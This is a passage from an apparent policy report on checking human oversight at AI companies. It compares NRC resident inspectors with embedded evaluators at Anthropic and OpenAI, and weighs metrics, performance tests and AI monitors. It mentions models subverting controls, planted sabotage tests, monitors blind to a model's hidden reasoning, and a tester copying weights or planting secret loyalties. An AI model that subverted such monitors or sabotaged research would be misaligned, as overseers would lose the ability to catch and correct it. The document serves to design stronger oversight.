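| Retrospective reviews of oversight | Whether work that people reviewed has fewer faults | Some faults stay hidden, and companies define "review" differently | Moderate to high |
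| AI permissions | Which actions agents may take without a person's approval | Practice may differ from the written list | Moderate to high |

A company could collect data on AI use in decisions by adding a short survey to the form that people already sign before a training run. They would report whether AI drafted the memo, supplied the options, or raised a concern that changed the decision. Tracking researchers' time would require software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories, and employees may object to it. The list of AI permissions is the best place for a regulator to start, because a company already has to decide what its agents may do. If the list shows that an agent can start a large training run without approval, the person in the required post doesn't actually control whether such runs happen.

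Retrospective reviews take the most work but come closest to measuring whether oversight does any good. For example, suppose 4% of unreviewed changes later turn out to have faults. If the rate among reviewed changes is 1%, the reviewers are removing about three quarters of the faults, but if it is 3.8%, they are removing only about a twentieth. For this comparison, the company would have to choose at random which changes people review. It normally sends them the riskiest ones, which makes review look less effective than it is.

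Chan and colleagues also suggest an experiment much like a planted test, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage research and counts how often the company's oversight catches the attempt. The experiment has to run in a closed environment for safety, so it may not show how busy people behave on real work.

The companies would collect most of this information themselves and could slant it in their favour. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent organisations help to check it, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures. One workable arrangement would be for the regulator to see the full records, including planted tests and individual decisions, and for the public to see yearly totals for each company. Each approver should see their own results, but the chief executive should not see results by name, because one bad score could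 be used as an excuse to remove an approver who had refused an order.

### Inspectors who work on site

The interviews and planted tests are easier to carry out from inside the company. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They are government employees who each work at one site, and section 50.70 of the agency's rules requires the plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees. The plant's owner cannot send them away. An inspector normally cannot shut down a reactor alone, but can report a problem to the agency, which can.

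Inspectors may grow too close to the people they inspect. An NRC memo reproduced with Stello's paper records that in 1987 the agency had just decided to limit inspectors to five years at one site. Several inspectors strongly opposed the limit. A shorter limit might suit AI companies, where high salaries add to the temptation, but it would remove inspectors soon after they had learned how the company works.

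AI companies now invite in similar outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

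These terms are stricter on the company than those for METR's November report on automated research, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about those redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, declined to give the committee the unredacted report because the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Lawmakers therefore have to trust a judgement without seeing the evidence for it, which an agency with a resident inspector would not have to do.

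In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave them narrower access than that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that the start-up Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to advise OpenAI's researchers.

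The fourth organisation, the research nonprofit Transluce, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour over six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may publicly report what access OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

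| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, by law | Like a risk assessor's, by agreement | Selected models, records and staff |
| Length of stay | Years | Ongoing | Four months and six weeks |
| Who can end it | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Limits on publication | The government's own rules | Redactions in set categories | Redactions, plus other limits |
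| Power to stop work | Through the agency | None | None, but Transluce can appeal to a board committee |

Of these evaluators, Transluce comes closest to being able to stop something. Its full findings will go to the committee in the last cell, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. An evaluator who found that nobody was really checking reward changes could report it to the committee without going through the chief executive, but the committee would still have to agree and act.

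OpenAI's terms would also hinder unannounced interviews. Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Peach Bottom worker would not have been on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat either. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. No law required these pilots, and short pilots with narrow access are better than none, but a regulator could not rely on them to find an empty post.

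Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing inspectors in the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them, as METR discloses, are socially close to people at AI companies. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence but does not answer the objection about authority.

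*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and how well it aligns its models. They would report problems to a designated senior employee responsible for safety. That works for reporting a faulty monitor, but a complaint about the chief executive would have to go to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

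### Three substitutes for a headcount

If a regulator can measure whether oversight works, it may not need to require a minimum number of people. It could instead set a result for the company to achieve, rely on outside evaluators, or accept AI monitors. Each can replace some of what a post-holder does.

| Substitute | Does it catch errors? | Does it limit the company's leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based duty | Yes, if the tests resemble real faults | Only if someone tests the leaders' own powers |
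| Outside evaluators | Some, because a small team sees only a sample | Partly through publicity, and more if they can block a decision |
| AI monitors | Yes, at volumes that people could not handle | No, if the company controls them |

A performance-based duty would work like the staffing plans that the NRC now accepts for new reactors, except that the plan might include no people. For instance, a company might have to stop 95% of planted harmful changes before they reach a model. For catching errors, this would work better than a headcount, since a company could not comply by hiring people who approve everything. It would also let the company adopt better tools. Like NuScale's simulator trials, though, the test could not cover kinds of faults that nobody had thought of.

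The same company could pass with AI systems that obey only its chief executive. To limit the executive, the law would have to test that person's power too. A tester could receive the chief executive's credentials and try to copy the weights or give a model a secret loyalty. If the tester succeeded without anyone else's consent, the company would fail. This test would be valuable even if the law also required the posts. But it shows only what the executive could do on the day of the test, and an executive who controls the software could change the permissions the next morning. The regulator would need an immediate report of every such change and the right to test again.

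Outside evaluators can limit leaders in a way that a test can't, because they can hear about an improper order and tell others. They need a legal right to stay, a budget the company does not control, and permission to speak to any employee. They could also have the power to block a decision, but that would make them required post-holders with a different employer, and the same objection about an unaccountable veto would apply. They are less effective at catching errors, because six people cannot read what thousands of agents produce, although they can find out whether anyone else is reading it.

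Unlike people, AI monitors can examine every change at any hour without getting bored, and they cost little compared with a delayed training run. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the AI check caught far more of them than people did. This makes AI monitors the strongest candidate to replace people for routine checks. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A monitor may also share the blind spots of the model it watches, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data.

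A monitor is a weaker check on the chief executive, who could have it ignore one account while it kept producing clean reports about the others. A regulator could reduce this risk by running its own monitor on computers the company cannot alter and having it report any attempt to copy weights or change the list of approvers. This monitor would detect the executive's computer commands but not in-person conversations. Someone would also have to respond to its alarms around the clock.
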